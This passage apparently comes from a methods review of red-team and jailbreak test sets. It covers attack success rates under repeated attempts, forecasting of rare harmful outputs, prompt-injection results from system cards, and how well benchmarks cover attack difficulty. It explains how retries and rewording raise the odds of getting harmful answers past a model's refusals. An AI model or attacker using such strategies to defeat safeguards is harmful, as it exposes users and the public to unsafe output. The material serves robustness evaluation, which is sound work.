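Many test sets combine attacks from more than one kind of writer. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of 224 Korean attacks that the company used to test the model. Some came from its internal annotators and others from an in-house red-teaming event. Multi-turn conversations make up 78% of the set, with a median of six messages and a maximum of 78.

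GPT-5 judged the responses of four models. The company tested each model with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering.

| ASR | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| A.X K1 | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1% | 40.6% |

The set is neither too weak nor too strong for these models. When the models run without thinking, it clearly separates A.X K2 and Qwen3.5 from the other two, which many larger sets fail to do. Its attacks may not be spread evenly from weak to strong, though, since 224 attacks of medium difficulty could produce the same four rates.

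Thinking changed the ranking, making A.X K2 fail nearly three times as often and cutting GLM-5.1's failures by more than a third. An attack can therefore be strong against a model in one mode and weak in the other, so evaluators should treat the two modes as separate models when they calibrate attacks.

The set is much less informative about individual types of harm. Only 28 attacks concern information and safety violations. With thinking turned off, three of these succeeded against A.X K2 and seven against Qwen3.5. The 95% intervals for the two success rates, 4% to 27% and 13% to 43%, overlap widely.

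SK Telecom doesn't report results separately for each group of attack writers, so readers can't tell whether the annotators wrote stronger attacks than the people at the event. The test may also have favoured the company's newest model, A.X K2. If the writers had practised on A.X K1, for example, they might have chosen attacks that exploited its weaknesses, which would make the improvement from A.X K1 to A.X K2 look larger than it was.

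### Are expert attacks harder than crowd or machine attacks?

To compare sources fairly, researchers need to run them on the same models with the same judge and equal budgets. The study by Wei and colleagues comes closest to this in comparing machines with experts. Given the same number of queries, their automated system found more failures than the expert testers, contrary to the usual ranking. But the experts' attacks may each have been harder to resist.

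A fair comparison of people and programs could also give them equal time or equal money instead of equal queries. A person may think for several minutes before sending a message, while a program can send thousands in that time. A limit on queries therefore stops the program from using its main advantage, and a limit on hours would probably favour it more. Cost may be the best basis for comparison when the question is what a real attacker could achieve, but the total would have to include the expert's wages as well as the computing bill.

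Nasr and colleagues ran automated attacks alongside their contest. A contestant's attack counted only if the agent carried out both the attacker's instruction and the user's original request, while an automated attack only had to achieve the first. For the main results, the researchers scored both groups on the attacker's instruction alone. However, the contestants had still worked under the stricter rule, and might have found more attacks, or different ones, without it.

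The evidence that crowds write easy attacks is also weaker than it seems, because the crowdworkers who wrote the Anthropic collection were attacking 2022 models. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, members of the public successfully attacked all 13 models, including the most robust. Some of them were no doubt as skilled as professional testers, so "crowd" and "expert" are poor labels for the two ends of a difficulty scale.

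No study seems to have calibrated crowd, expert and machine attacks on the same panel of models. Spagliardi and colleagues' calibration of the Anthropic collection covers only crowdworkers' attacks. The 2,679 contest attacks would be a good starting point because they already have results from 15 models. Researchers could ask paid crowdworkers, specialists and automated systems to write new attacks for the same scenarios, run them all on the same models, and compare the average and spread of difficulty across the groups.

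## How repeated attempts change the difficulty of an attack

An attack that usually fails can still succeed if the attacker keeps sending it. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. How hard an attack is to resist therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

### Counting attempts

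Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two common ways of calculating an ASR. A one-shot ASR is the share of goals achieved with one response per goal. A top-1-of-K ASR is the share of goals achieved by at least one of K responses per goal.

Suppose a prompt succeeds with probability p on each attempt. The model resists one attempt with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, it resists all K with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

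1 − (1 − p)^K

A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392.

Allowing retries makes an attack harder for a model to resist, even when the wording stays the same. An attack's difficulty is defined by the robustness a model needs to resist it half the time. To resist all of 50 attempts half the time, a model has to resist each one 98.6% of the time. Under the two-parameter model with a = 1.5, this takes 2.8 more units of robustness than resisting a single attempt half the time. With ten attempts, the difference is 1.8 units.

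With enough retries, even the earlier set of 30 weak attacks (b = −2) can separate robust models. Given 50 attempts per attack, models at θ = 2 and θ = 3 would fail an average of 3.5 and 0.8 of the 30, instead of almost none. But this takes 1,500 responses per model, and judge errors add up. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would record a success for about 40% of the attacks that a model always resists.

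Retries also don't widen a set's range of difficulty, because they move all attacks with the same discrimination up the scale by the same amount.

These calculations assume that each attempt has an independent chance of success. If a model always resists some prompts and always fails on others, retrying a prompt doesn't change the result. An evaluator who collects only one response per prompt can't tell which case applies.

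### Three sets with the same one-shot ASR

Suppose three test sets all have a one-shot ASR of 10% against the same model. In the equal set, every prompt succeeds with probability p = 0.10. In the split set, a tenth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do. In the graded set, p follows a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, so half of the prompts succeed less than about 5% of the time, and a quarter less than about 1%.

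To get the ASR after K attempts, the evaluator averages 1 − (1 − p)^K over the prompts in each set:

| Attempts per prompt | Equal set | Split set | Graded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 45% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 10% | 72% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 10% | 91% |

The one-shot ASR is only the average of p, so an evaluator can't tell from it which of these sets they have. A developer who saw 10% would expect a persistent attacker to achieve nearly every goal if they assumed the equal set, but to gain nothing from retries if they assumed the split set. Reporting the ASR at several values of K reveals much more about how the attacks are spread from weak to strong.

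Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of sampling settings and collected 49 responses per request for each combination. The one-shot ASR stayed around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, where responses are most random. But the top-1-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave more of them a small chance of success instead of almost none, which is enough when the attacker has 49 tries.

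### Comparing attacks under different counting rules

A method can look much stronger than another because it gets more attempts. In an example given by Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own method on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an established one. The established method optimised text to add to each request over 500 steps, but then generated only one response using the final text. The new method generated 392 responses per request under varied sampling settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one to send to the judge.

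The 0.89 is therefore close to a top-1-of-392 ASR, while the 0.31 is a one-shot ASR. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these figures. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established method 392 tries too, using prompts from different steps of its search.

Their next example uses no attack method. They took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' large comparison of jailbreaks and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best of the 17 jailbreaks had a reported ASR of 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%.

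The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so the gap between them means little. Some of the 160 requests, including the one about dating apps, were harmless, so 0.83 is a poor estimate of how often the model can be made to do harm. It is still useful as a baseline. A new jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should beat the plain request with 50 attempts, because otherwise its apparent strength may come entirely from the retries.

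### Why success slows down as attempts increase

For a single prompt with a fixed success probability p per attempt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If p is 0.10, it falls by a factor of about 190 with every 50 attempts. Across a whole test set, researchers have often found that the share of unbroken prompts falls much more slowly, roughly following a power law, so each doubling of the number of attempts divides that share by about the same factor.

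Schaeffer and colleagues explain how both can be true. After K attempts, most prompts with p well above 1/K have succeeded at least once, and those that haven't mostly have a p near or below 1/K. The share of prompts that have never succeeded therefore depends on how many have such small probabilities. As K grows, the remaining prompts are increasingly difficult, so this share falls more slowly than any single prompt's chance of never having succeeded.

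They also prove that if the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(s−1), the unbroken share eventually falls in proportion to K^(−s). Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the results implies this kind of lower tail. (Their result is for the negative logarithm of the ASR, which almost equals the unbroken share once the ASR is near 100%.) For a Beta(α, β) distribution, s equals α. The graded set has α = 0.5, so quadrupling the attempts roughly halves the share of unbroken prompts. A set with more probabilities near zero would have a smaller s, and extra attempts would help the attacker less.

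On 159 prompts from HarmBench, the results for several well-known models fitted this account. Llama 3 8B was an exception, because every prompt worked within the attempts allowed. It had no tail of prompts that rarely worked, and the share of prompts that had not yet worked fell faster than a power law as attempts increased.

An evaluator can use this relationship to predict the effect of many attempts from the results of fewer. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the one-attempt success rates and use it to calculate the ASR for larger K. On simulated data, this estimated s with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a line to the ASR at different values of K. However, 100 samples per prompt can't distinguish a p of one in a thousand from one in a million, so predictions in that range depend on the shape of the fitted distribution.

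#### Is it really a power law?

The forecast can change greatly if success probabilities follow a different distribution. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that success probabilities across prompts are approximately log-normal, meaning the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. He tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on harmful requests from AdvBench, making a small random change to the prompt on each attempt. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely small probabilities than a power-law tail, so s rises slowly as attempts accumulate instead of staying constant.

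In Biroli's fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the median prompt has a success rate of about 1.2%, and roughly two thirds of prompts fall between 0.2% and 7%. His formula gives an s of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. After 100 attempts, about 37% of prompts should remain unbroken. An evaluator who assumed that s stayed at 0.5 would predict that 3.7% remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, while the log-normal distribution predicts about 0.4%. In a set of 400 prompts, these predictions amount to about 15 and two unbroken prompts, respectively.

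The two distributions can look alike over the first hundred attempts, which is as far as many evaluations go. Biroli checked his predictions with up to 10,000 attempts, but on small models, and mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which users of a hosted model can't do. A rival analysis by Feng and colleagues, as Biroli describes it, assumes a Beta distribution and extrapolates from 100 samples to 1,000. Relying on either distribution far beyond the number of attempts tested would be unwise.

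The size of the set also limits what evaluators can observe. Once only the hardest prompt in a finite set remains, the share of prompts still unbroken falls exponentially at that prompt's rate, regardless of how difficulty is distributed in the wider population of attacks. Biroli thinks this explains some reports that progress follows a power law at first and eventually becomes faster.

### Estimating rare failures

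Retries matter most for highly robust models, because single responses reveal so little about them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plain harmful requests to five small open-weight models. They generated one response at the least random setting, then 10,000 more at temperature 1. Four of the models looked very safe at first:

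| Requests with a harmful response | Single response | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few attempts, but on more after about 1,000 attempts. A ranking of these two models is therefore incomplete unless it states the number of attempts.

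Generating 10,000 responses per request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that often produces harmful responses. They then sample from this version and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe one. A response that is a thousand times less likely from the original counts as a thousandth of a response. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

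This method works only with access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. The experiments also didn't include multi-turn conversations or models that reason before answering. When a harmful response is so rare that 10,000 samples contain none, nobody can check the estimate directly.

#### Forecasting from the most successful attacks

A developer who has tried only 1,000 attacks may also want to know whether any of 100,000 would work. The answer depends on the attacks most likely to succeed, at the opposite end of the distribution from Schaeffer and colleagues' prompts that rarely succeed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate p for every attack in the small sample and extrapolate from the ten highest values. They assume that the negative logarithm of the highest p falls as a power law in the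 number of attacks.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 attacks, the top 1% each have a chance of success per attempt, p, of at least 0.001%, and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, attacks become ten times rarer and the negative natural logarithm of p falls by 40%, from 11.5 to 6.9. If it falls by another 40% with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the best of 10,000 attacks should have a p of about 1.6%, and the best of 100,000 about 8%. An evaluator could therefore forecast a serious weakness even if all 1,000 attacks had failed when tried once.

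Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts with machine-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

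Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment generated full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Its predictions of whether the highest p would exceed 0.5 were correct in 75% of cases.

The method's main assumption is that later attacks come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model, which their tests did not include. The method also depends heavily on ten attacks, so a different random sample could change the forecast noticeably.

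### Attempt budgets in system cards

Some system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's capabilities and safety, now state attack success by the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, in which the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. For indirect prompt injection, the card gives the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests, the estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

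The same card reports that average robustness per query on an internal prompt injection test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every query had the same independent chance of a successful attack, a model at 96.23% would resist every attack in a series of 100 queries only 2% of the time, and one at 99.79% would do so 81% of the time.

Anthropic gives results for 1 and 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an ASR for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also quotes 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, below OpenAI's figure of 27.0%. The two tests may have used different attacks, model versions or settings. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the two models, even though both results allow 15 attempts.

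An older result shows why it helps to measure attack success at several attempt counts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports ASRs of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If every goal had been equally vulnerable, the ASR after 100 attempts would have been about 99%. The figures closely fit a test set in which attacks succeed on 7.5% of attempts for 63% of goals and never succeed for the rest, which would give 34% after ten attempts. Other distributions could also fit, and a result for 1,000 attempts would help distinguish them. If the ASR were still 63%, evaluators would have good reason to think the remaining attacks were too weak for this model.

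A success rate calculated per attempt doesn't measure how many environments an attacker can breach with repeated attempts. In a browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported the percentage of attacks that succeeded, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That is an average of 1.4 successes per environment. About 75% of environments would have at least one success if the successes were spread at random, but the share could be as low as 1.4% if they were concentrated in a few vulnerable environments.

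The effect of repeated attempts also depends on whether they reuse the same prompt or try different attacks on the same goal. If each of fifteen attempts has a 2% chance of success, the attacker achieves the goal 26% of the time. If one of the fifteen has a 30% chance and the others have none, the average is still 2%, but the attacker achieves the goal 30% of the time. Variation in success rate among attacks on a single goal therefore helps the attacker, while variation between goals lowers the overall ASR, as in the split set.

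### What retries cannot supply

Resending a prompt only samples a model's responses to that exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most successful rewrite. Picking the best of 25 exaggerates the typical effect of rewording, but an evaluator who sent the original 10,000 times would probably have seen no harmful response.

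Larger differences between attacks can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. More attempts in the coding environment would not have revealed that weakness.

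Forecasts are also limited to the kinds of attack in the set. If a set contains only single-message attacks in English, an evaluator can estimate how the model would respond to thousands more of them, but the estimate doesn't apply to long conversations, other languages or instructions hidden in a web page. To measure how difficult those attacks are, someone has to write them and add them to the set.

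## How much of the range existing benchmarks cover

Evaluators need to know which levels of difficulty a test set lacks before they add attacks to it. Sun and colleagues propose two measures for finding these gaps and have calculated them for 25 benchmarks, none of which tests safety. The evidence for safety benchmarks is cruder and consists mostly of how many models score near the maximum.

### Measuring mismatch and gaps

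Sun and colleagues place each item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. They compare the benchmark's difficulties with a target distribution, the mix of difficulties the evaluator wants the score to reflect.

The Wasserstein distance, W, is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match the target. For n items, an evaluator sorts the benchmark's difficulties z and the target's difficulties u from easiest to hardest, and averages the differences:

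W = (|z₁ − u₁| + … + |zₙ − uₙ|) / n

The maximum gap, G, is the widest stretch of the scale that contains no item. It can lie between two neighbouring items or between an end of the scale and the nearest item.

Suppose a set has five attacks, with b = −2, −1.6, −1.2, −0.8 and 2. If we rescale these values so that the weakest attack is at 0 and the strongest is at 1, the attacks lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. An even spread would put them at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and their mean, W, is 0.22. G is 0.7, the gap between 0.3 and 1.

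### What the two measures guarantee

Sun and colleagues prove three theorems about these measures. One uses W to limit how far a benchmark can distort a comparison between two models. Let Δ(z) be the second model's lead over the first on items of difficulty z, and suppose this lead changes by at most L per unit of difficulty. If D is the average lead on the benchmark and D* is the average lead on the target, then:

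|D − D*| ≤ L × W

If D* is larger than L × W, the benchmark must rank the two models in the same order as the target.

Suppose model A resists 95% of the weakest attacks and 5% of the strongest, model B resists 80% and 30%, and both rates fall linearly with difficulty. B leads by 55% to 50% over an even spread of difficulty, but A leads by 66% to 64% on the five-attack set. B's lead runs from −15 to +25 percentage points across the scale, so L is 0.4 and L × W is about 0.09. Because this exceeds B's true lead of 0.05, the theorem could not rule out the reversal.

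The order can reverse only because the two models' curves cross. The one-parameter model that Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty does not allow crossing, because it gives the more able model a better chance on every item. If that model is right, a poor spread of difficulty can shrink a lead until noise hides it but cannot reverse the expected order. But real models may have different strengths, in which case the order can reverse.

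The guarantee is also weak for small leads, because evaluators see only a limited number of responses. With n attacks and k responses to each, a version of the theorem that holds with 95% probability adds √(2 ln 40 / nk) to the bound. For 400 attacks and one response each, this term is 0.14, so the guarantee can apply only to leads of more than 14 percentage points.

Another theorem assumes that two models differ by an average of ρ across the whole scale, but that nobody knows at which difficulties. For a given target, let V be the average difference measured in the worst case, over all the places the difference could lie. The theorem states that V equals ρ if the target is uniform (evenly spread) and is less than ρ for every other target, because an uneven target gives less weight to some part of the scale, and the models may differ there.

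This result depends on the scale used to measure difficulty. ρ is an even average over that scale, so the theorem assumes that equal lengths of it matter equally. If an evaluator instead measured difficulty by the share of the panel that an attack beats, the same argument would favour a different set of attacks, spread evenly on the new scale.

The remaining theorem, about G, considers a model that improves by at least a fixed amount on every item in a difficulty range of width w. If w is no larger than G, the whole range could fall inside the gap, where the benchmark has no items. No statistical test can then guarantee a probability of detecting the improvement that is higher than the test's false-alarm rate, however many times the evaluator reruns the benchmark. If w is larger than G, the range must contain at least one benchmark item, and the probability of detection approaches 1 with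 more reruns.

In the five-attack set, a developer could in principle make a model much better at resisting attacks with difficulties between 0.3 and 1 without changing its score. This is the worst case. Ordinary improvements are easier to see because they make the model more likely to resist every attack. Under the two-parameter model with a = 1.5, improving from θ = 0 to θ = 1 raises the expected score on the five attacks from 71% to 81%. On five attacks spaced evenly from b = −2 to b = 2, the same improvement raises it from 50% to 69%. Because of the gap, the score rises by only about half as much as it would on the evenly spaced set.

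### Results for 25 benchmarks

The 25 benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, agentic tasks, science, logic, instruction following and medicine. Sun and colleagues used an even spread as the target throughout.

| Measure | Benchmarks at or above 0.10 | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from an even spread (W) | 10 of 25 | 0.036 (CORE-Bench Hard) | 0.178 (ScienceQA) |
| Maximum gap (G) | 8 of 25 | 0.027 (ZebraLogic) | 0.217 (AMC23) |

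The 0.10 line is only a convention for marking large values of W. For comparison, a benchmark with nearly all its items at one end of the scale would have a W of about 0.5.

Uncertainty in the difficulty estimates barely affects W, whose standard deviation was typically about 0.011. It affects G more, with standard deviations between 0.017 and 0.041, because G depends on only two neighbouring items.

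Large gaps are partly due to benchmarks having few items. Six of the eight benchmarks with a G of at least 0.10 have 50 items or fewer. If 30 difficulties were drawn at random from an even distribution and rescaled in the same way, the largest gap would average about 0.14. Three 30-problem sets from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, have gaps of 0.12 to 0.18, which is roughly what chance would produce.

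The gaps in larger benchmarks are too large to be explained by chance. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has a gap of 0.165, while random difficulties would leave a gap of about 0.035. Across all 25 benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found that the median gap was 3.85 times as large as in a random set of the same size. They add that a gap limits what a benchmark can detect even when the gap is explained by the benchmark's small size. A red-team set with 30 attacks per harm category would have the same problem within each category.

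### Missing difficulty beyond the ends

Sun and colleagues scale difficulty separately for each benchmark, setting its easiest item to 0 and its hardest to 1. The gaps at the two ends of the scale are therefore always zero. If a benchmark has no hard items, the hardest item it does have is still set to 1, and neither measure shows that hard items are missing.

W and G can misleadingly improve when a set loses its only attack that could challenge a robust model. Deleting the only strong attack from the five-attack set leaves the other four at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which lowers W from 0.22 to 0.08 and G from 0.70 to 0.33.

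The same problem affects comparisons between sets. Suppose one set has 30 attacks spread evenly from b = −3 to b = −1, and another has 30 spread evenly from b = −3 to b = 3. Both sets have W = 0.009 and G = 0.034. With a = 1.5, the standard error of θ for a robust model (θ = 2) is about 2.0 on the narrow set and 0.41 on the wide one.

Evaluators can avoid this by setting the ends of the scale in advance to the lowest and highest robustness they want to measure. If the scale runs from b = −3 to b = 3, deleting the strong attack from the five-attack set raises G from 0.47 to 0.63, as it should. The definition of G already allows for gaps at the ends, so only the rescaling has to change. The attacks also need difficulty estimates from a common panel.

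W rises when many items cluster at one end of the difficulty range. For example, if every model resists the same 60 attacks in a set of 100, those attacks get almost identical difficulty estimates near 0. W reflects this clustering only if the evaluators keep such attacks, and safety calibrations usually drop them.

Both measures also count every item equally, regardless of how well it discriminates. An attack with discrimination a = 0.3 counts as filling a gap just as much as one with a = 1.5, but its peak information is only 1/25 as high. Sun and colleagues have some grounds for ignoring this, since the equal-discrimination model had the better BIC on 21 of their 25 benchmarks, and the richer model fitted poorly on the other four.

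The assumption that items discriminate equally is riskier for safety benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues report that the standard deviation of item discrimination (a) ranges from 46% of its mean on SimpleSafetyTests to 97% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons. On AIR-Bench 2024, a small number of items supply most of the information. A benchmark like that could have no visible gaps in item difficulty and still measure poorly over long stretches of the scale. Plotting its test information at each level of robustness would reveal this.

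### Is an even spread the right target for safety?

Sun and colleagues recommend a uniform target across difficulties only when evaluators have no information about which difficulties matter. Safety evaluators often have that information. For example, a regulator with a threshold needs attacks near that threshold, and a leaderboard should have most of its attacks at the difficulties where its models cluster.

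A test set meant to estimate real-world harm needs to weight attacks by the harm they cause, which can differ from both their frequency and an even spread across difficulty levels. Suppose 90% of the attacks on a deployed model are weak, 9% are middling and 1% are strong, and they succeed 10%, 40% and 90% of the time respectively. If a successful middling attack does ten times as much harm as a successful weak one, and a successful strong one does a hundred times as much, strong attacks cause two thirds of the total harm. They would get 1% of the weight in a test set that copied the frequency of real attacks, and a third in one spread evenly across the three groups.

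These proportions are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate because developers rarely learn about attacks that succeed unnoticed. An even spread is a sensible compromise for a public test set because its makers cannot predict how other people will use it.

A test set that matches the right target can still be too small. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If the evaluator is comparing a harm rate with half that rate and has a 5% false-alarm rate, as in the earlier example, a clean result on 1,000 attacks is stronger evidence than one reproduced failure only when the harm rate is above about 0.6%.

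Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that an even spread of difficulty helps benchmarks rank models. They removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make the spread in each more even, then compared each benchmark's ranking of models with the average ranking from the other seven. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Nearly all of the benchmarks already ranked models much as the others did, and much of the gain came from Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. Without it, the mean gain falls from 0.040 to 0.018. Spagliardi and colleagues had mixed results when they forced a spread on safety benchmarks, which also suggests that the benefit depends on how lopsided a benchmark was initially.

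### Ceilings on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues took results for four of their six benchmarks from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, and ran the other two themselves. A model's safety score is the share of items on which it responded safely.

| Benchmark | Content | Items | Models | Models above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team | Adversarial dialogues | 1,000 | 77 | 67 |
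| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 400 | 77 | 19 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Harmful requests | 100 | 77 | Some (no count given) |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Requests in 314 risk categories | 5,694 | 82 | 0 |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice safety questions | 11,435 | 29 | 0 |
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice biology questions | 1,273 | 29 | 0 |

The three benchmarks without a ceiling do not necessarily measure robustness better. SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio contain no attacks in the usual sense. On WMDP-Bio, the "safe" response is a wrong answer, so a model with little biology knowledge can score well, and the models in the study answered too many questions correctly to reach 0.95.

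AIR-Bench 2024 is the only one of the four sets of harmful requests on which no model came close to a perfect score. It may contain stronger items, or it may include requests that a well-behaved model would answer, since its categories come from regulations and company policies, which differ in what they forbid. Counting the models that score near the top cannot distinguish between these explanations.

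*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found the same pattern in a slightly larger HELM Safety pool of 81 models. Mean pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94 on the Anthropic collection, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful requests in XSTest, which also includes harmless ones. The mean on HarmBench was 0.67 when a response needed a perfect score from both judges to pass. Only two of HarmBench's 400 items dropped out of the analysis, so almost all of them separated at least some of the models.

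#### When does a ceiling count as saturation?

Researchers define saturation in different ways. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, calls a benchmark saturated if the gap between the best model and the median model is less than 5% of the possible score range. The Anthropic collection meets this definition, since more than half of the models tested on it score above 0.95. HarmBench probably doesn't, but 19 of the models tested on it are within five percentage points of each other, so a company choosing between those 19 would find it nearly as unhelpful as the Anthropic collection.

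*EvalSafetyGap* defines saturation in terms of the models of interest. It also rejects a universal cutoff score, because a gap that is meaningful on one benchmark can be noise on another. A score of 0.95 has a 95% interval of about 0.93 to 0.96 on 1,000 items, but about 0.89 to 0.98 on the 100 items of SimpleSafetyTests.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation with an index that compares the spread of scores among the top models with the error in those scores. Higher values mean more saturation. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, gets 0.22, and TruthfulQA gets 0.55. An index like this would suit red-team sets well because it can detect a ceiling that only the strongest models have reached.

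Evaluators also need to check that a ceiling comes from the models' robustness and not from a fault in the test. *ACEA* (2026) describes an arena in which an automated attacker and a defence compete over a target model. With the same attacker and defence, the attacker never succeeded against one target but succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds against a more permissive one. Those successes showed that the system could detect successful attacks, so the zeros against the first target were informative. Running a red-team set on one very fragile model provides the same check with little effort.

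### Can IRT still separate models at the ceiling?

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory distinguishes models even where their safety scores are close together. Their main example is the Anthropic collection, on which the 67 models with safety scores above 0.95 have θ estimates from 1.19 to 6.06. They point out that models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of θ.

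Those two models do differ in how often they fail. On 1,000 attacks, their scores correspond to 43 failures and one failure, and the 95% intervals for the failure rates (about 3.2% to 5.7%, and almost zero to 0.6%) are far apart. However, an evaluator can see the difference by counting failures, without fitting a statistical model.

The wide range of θ comes largely from the S-shaped curve, which stretches differences near the ends of the score range. Converting the scores 0.957 and 0.999 to log-odds is enough to put them 3.8 units apart, at 3.1 and 6.9. θ also ranks the models in nearly the same order as the safety score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks.

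Neighbouring models are much harder to separate. A model that scores above 0.95 on 1,000 attacks fails at most 49 of them, so the 67 models have only 50 possible scores and some must tie. The two-parameter model can break a tie by giving more weight to failures on highly discriminating attacks. But when few models fail an attack, its discrimination can only be estimated roughly.

Suppose one model fails three attacks and another fails the same three plus three more. Even in this favourable case, an exact test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.25, which is weak evidence that the first model is more robust. If the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of safe responses, it adds about three failures to each model's count, which is as large as the difference between the models.

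Estimates for the most robust models are also imprecise. When a model resists nearly every attack, the test information is roughly a² times the expected number of failures. With a = 1, the standard error is about 0.16 for a model expected to fail 43 attacks and about 1 for a model expected to fail one.

Spagliardi and colleagues give θ the same prior as difficulty (mean 0, standard deviation 1), which also pulls extreme estimates of θ towards 0. One model failed only one attack and has an estimate of 6.06, but under their published formula a model with that estimate should fail about seven attacks if a is 1 throughout, or four if a is 2. A weaker prior would therefore raise the model's estimate further. One unit of θ is also not one standard deviation of the tested models, since 67 of the 77 have estimates above 1.

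Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for the standard error but no values for individual models, and they show item difficulties only in scatter plots. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't report difficulty distributions for their eight benchmarks, though they released their calibration. Other researchers could use it to calculate W and G on a scale with fixed ends, which would be the first such measurement for safety benchmarks. They would need to add back the items that dropped out for lack of variation.

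### Floors

No safety benchmark with published results clearly has a floor, meaning a set of attacks that beat fragile models almost every time. However, researchers have looked much less closely at this end of the range.

The best evidence comes from HarmBench. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* reports mean scores of 0.776 for closed models accessed through an API and 0.507 for open-weight and similar models. The lower mean is far from the floor. If two open models resist 45% and 55% of HarmBench's attacks, they differ by about 2.8 standard errors. Near the ceiling, a set of this size usually couldn't distinguish two models one or two percentage points apart.

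Some of this spread may come from HarmBench's content, because a quarter of its items ask for copyrighted text, and whether a model reproduces that text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. The strict scoring rule also lowers every score. With a more lenient rule, the open models would score higher and more closed models would reach the ceiling.

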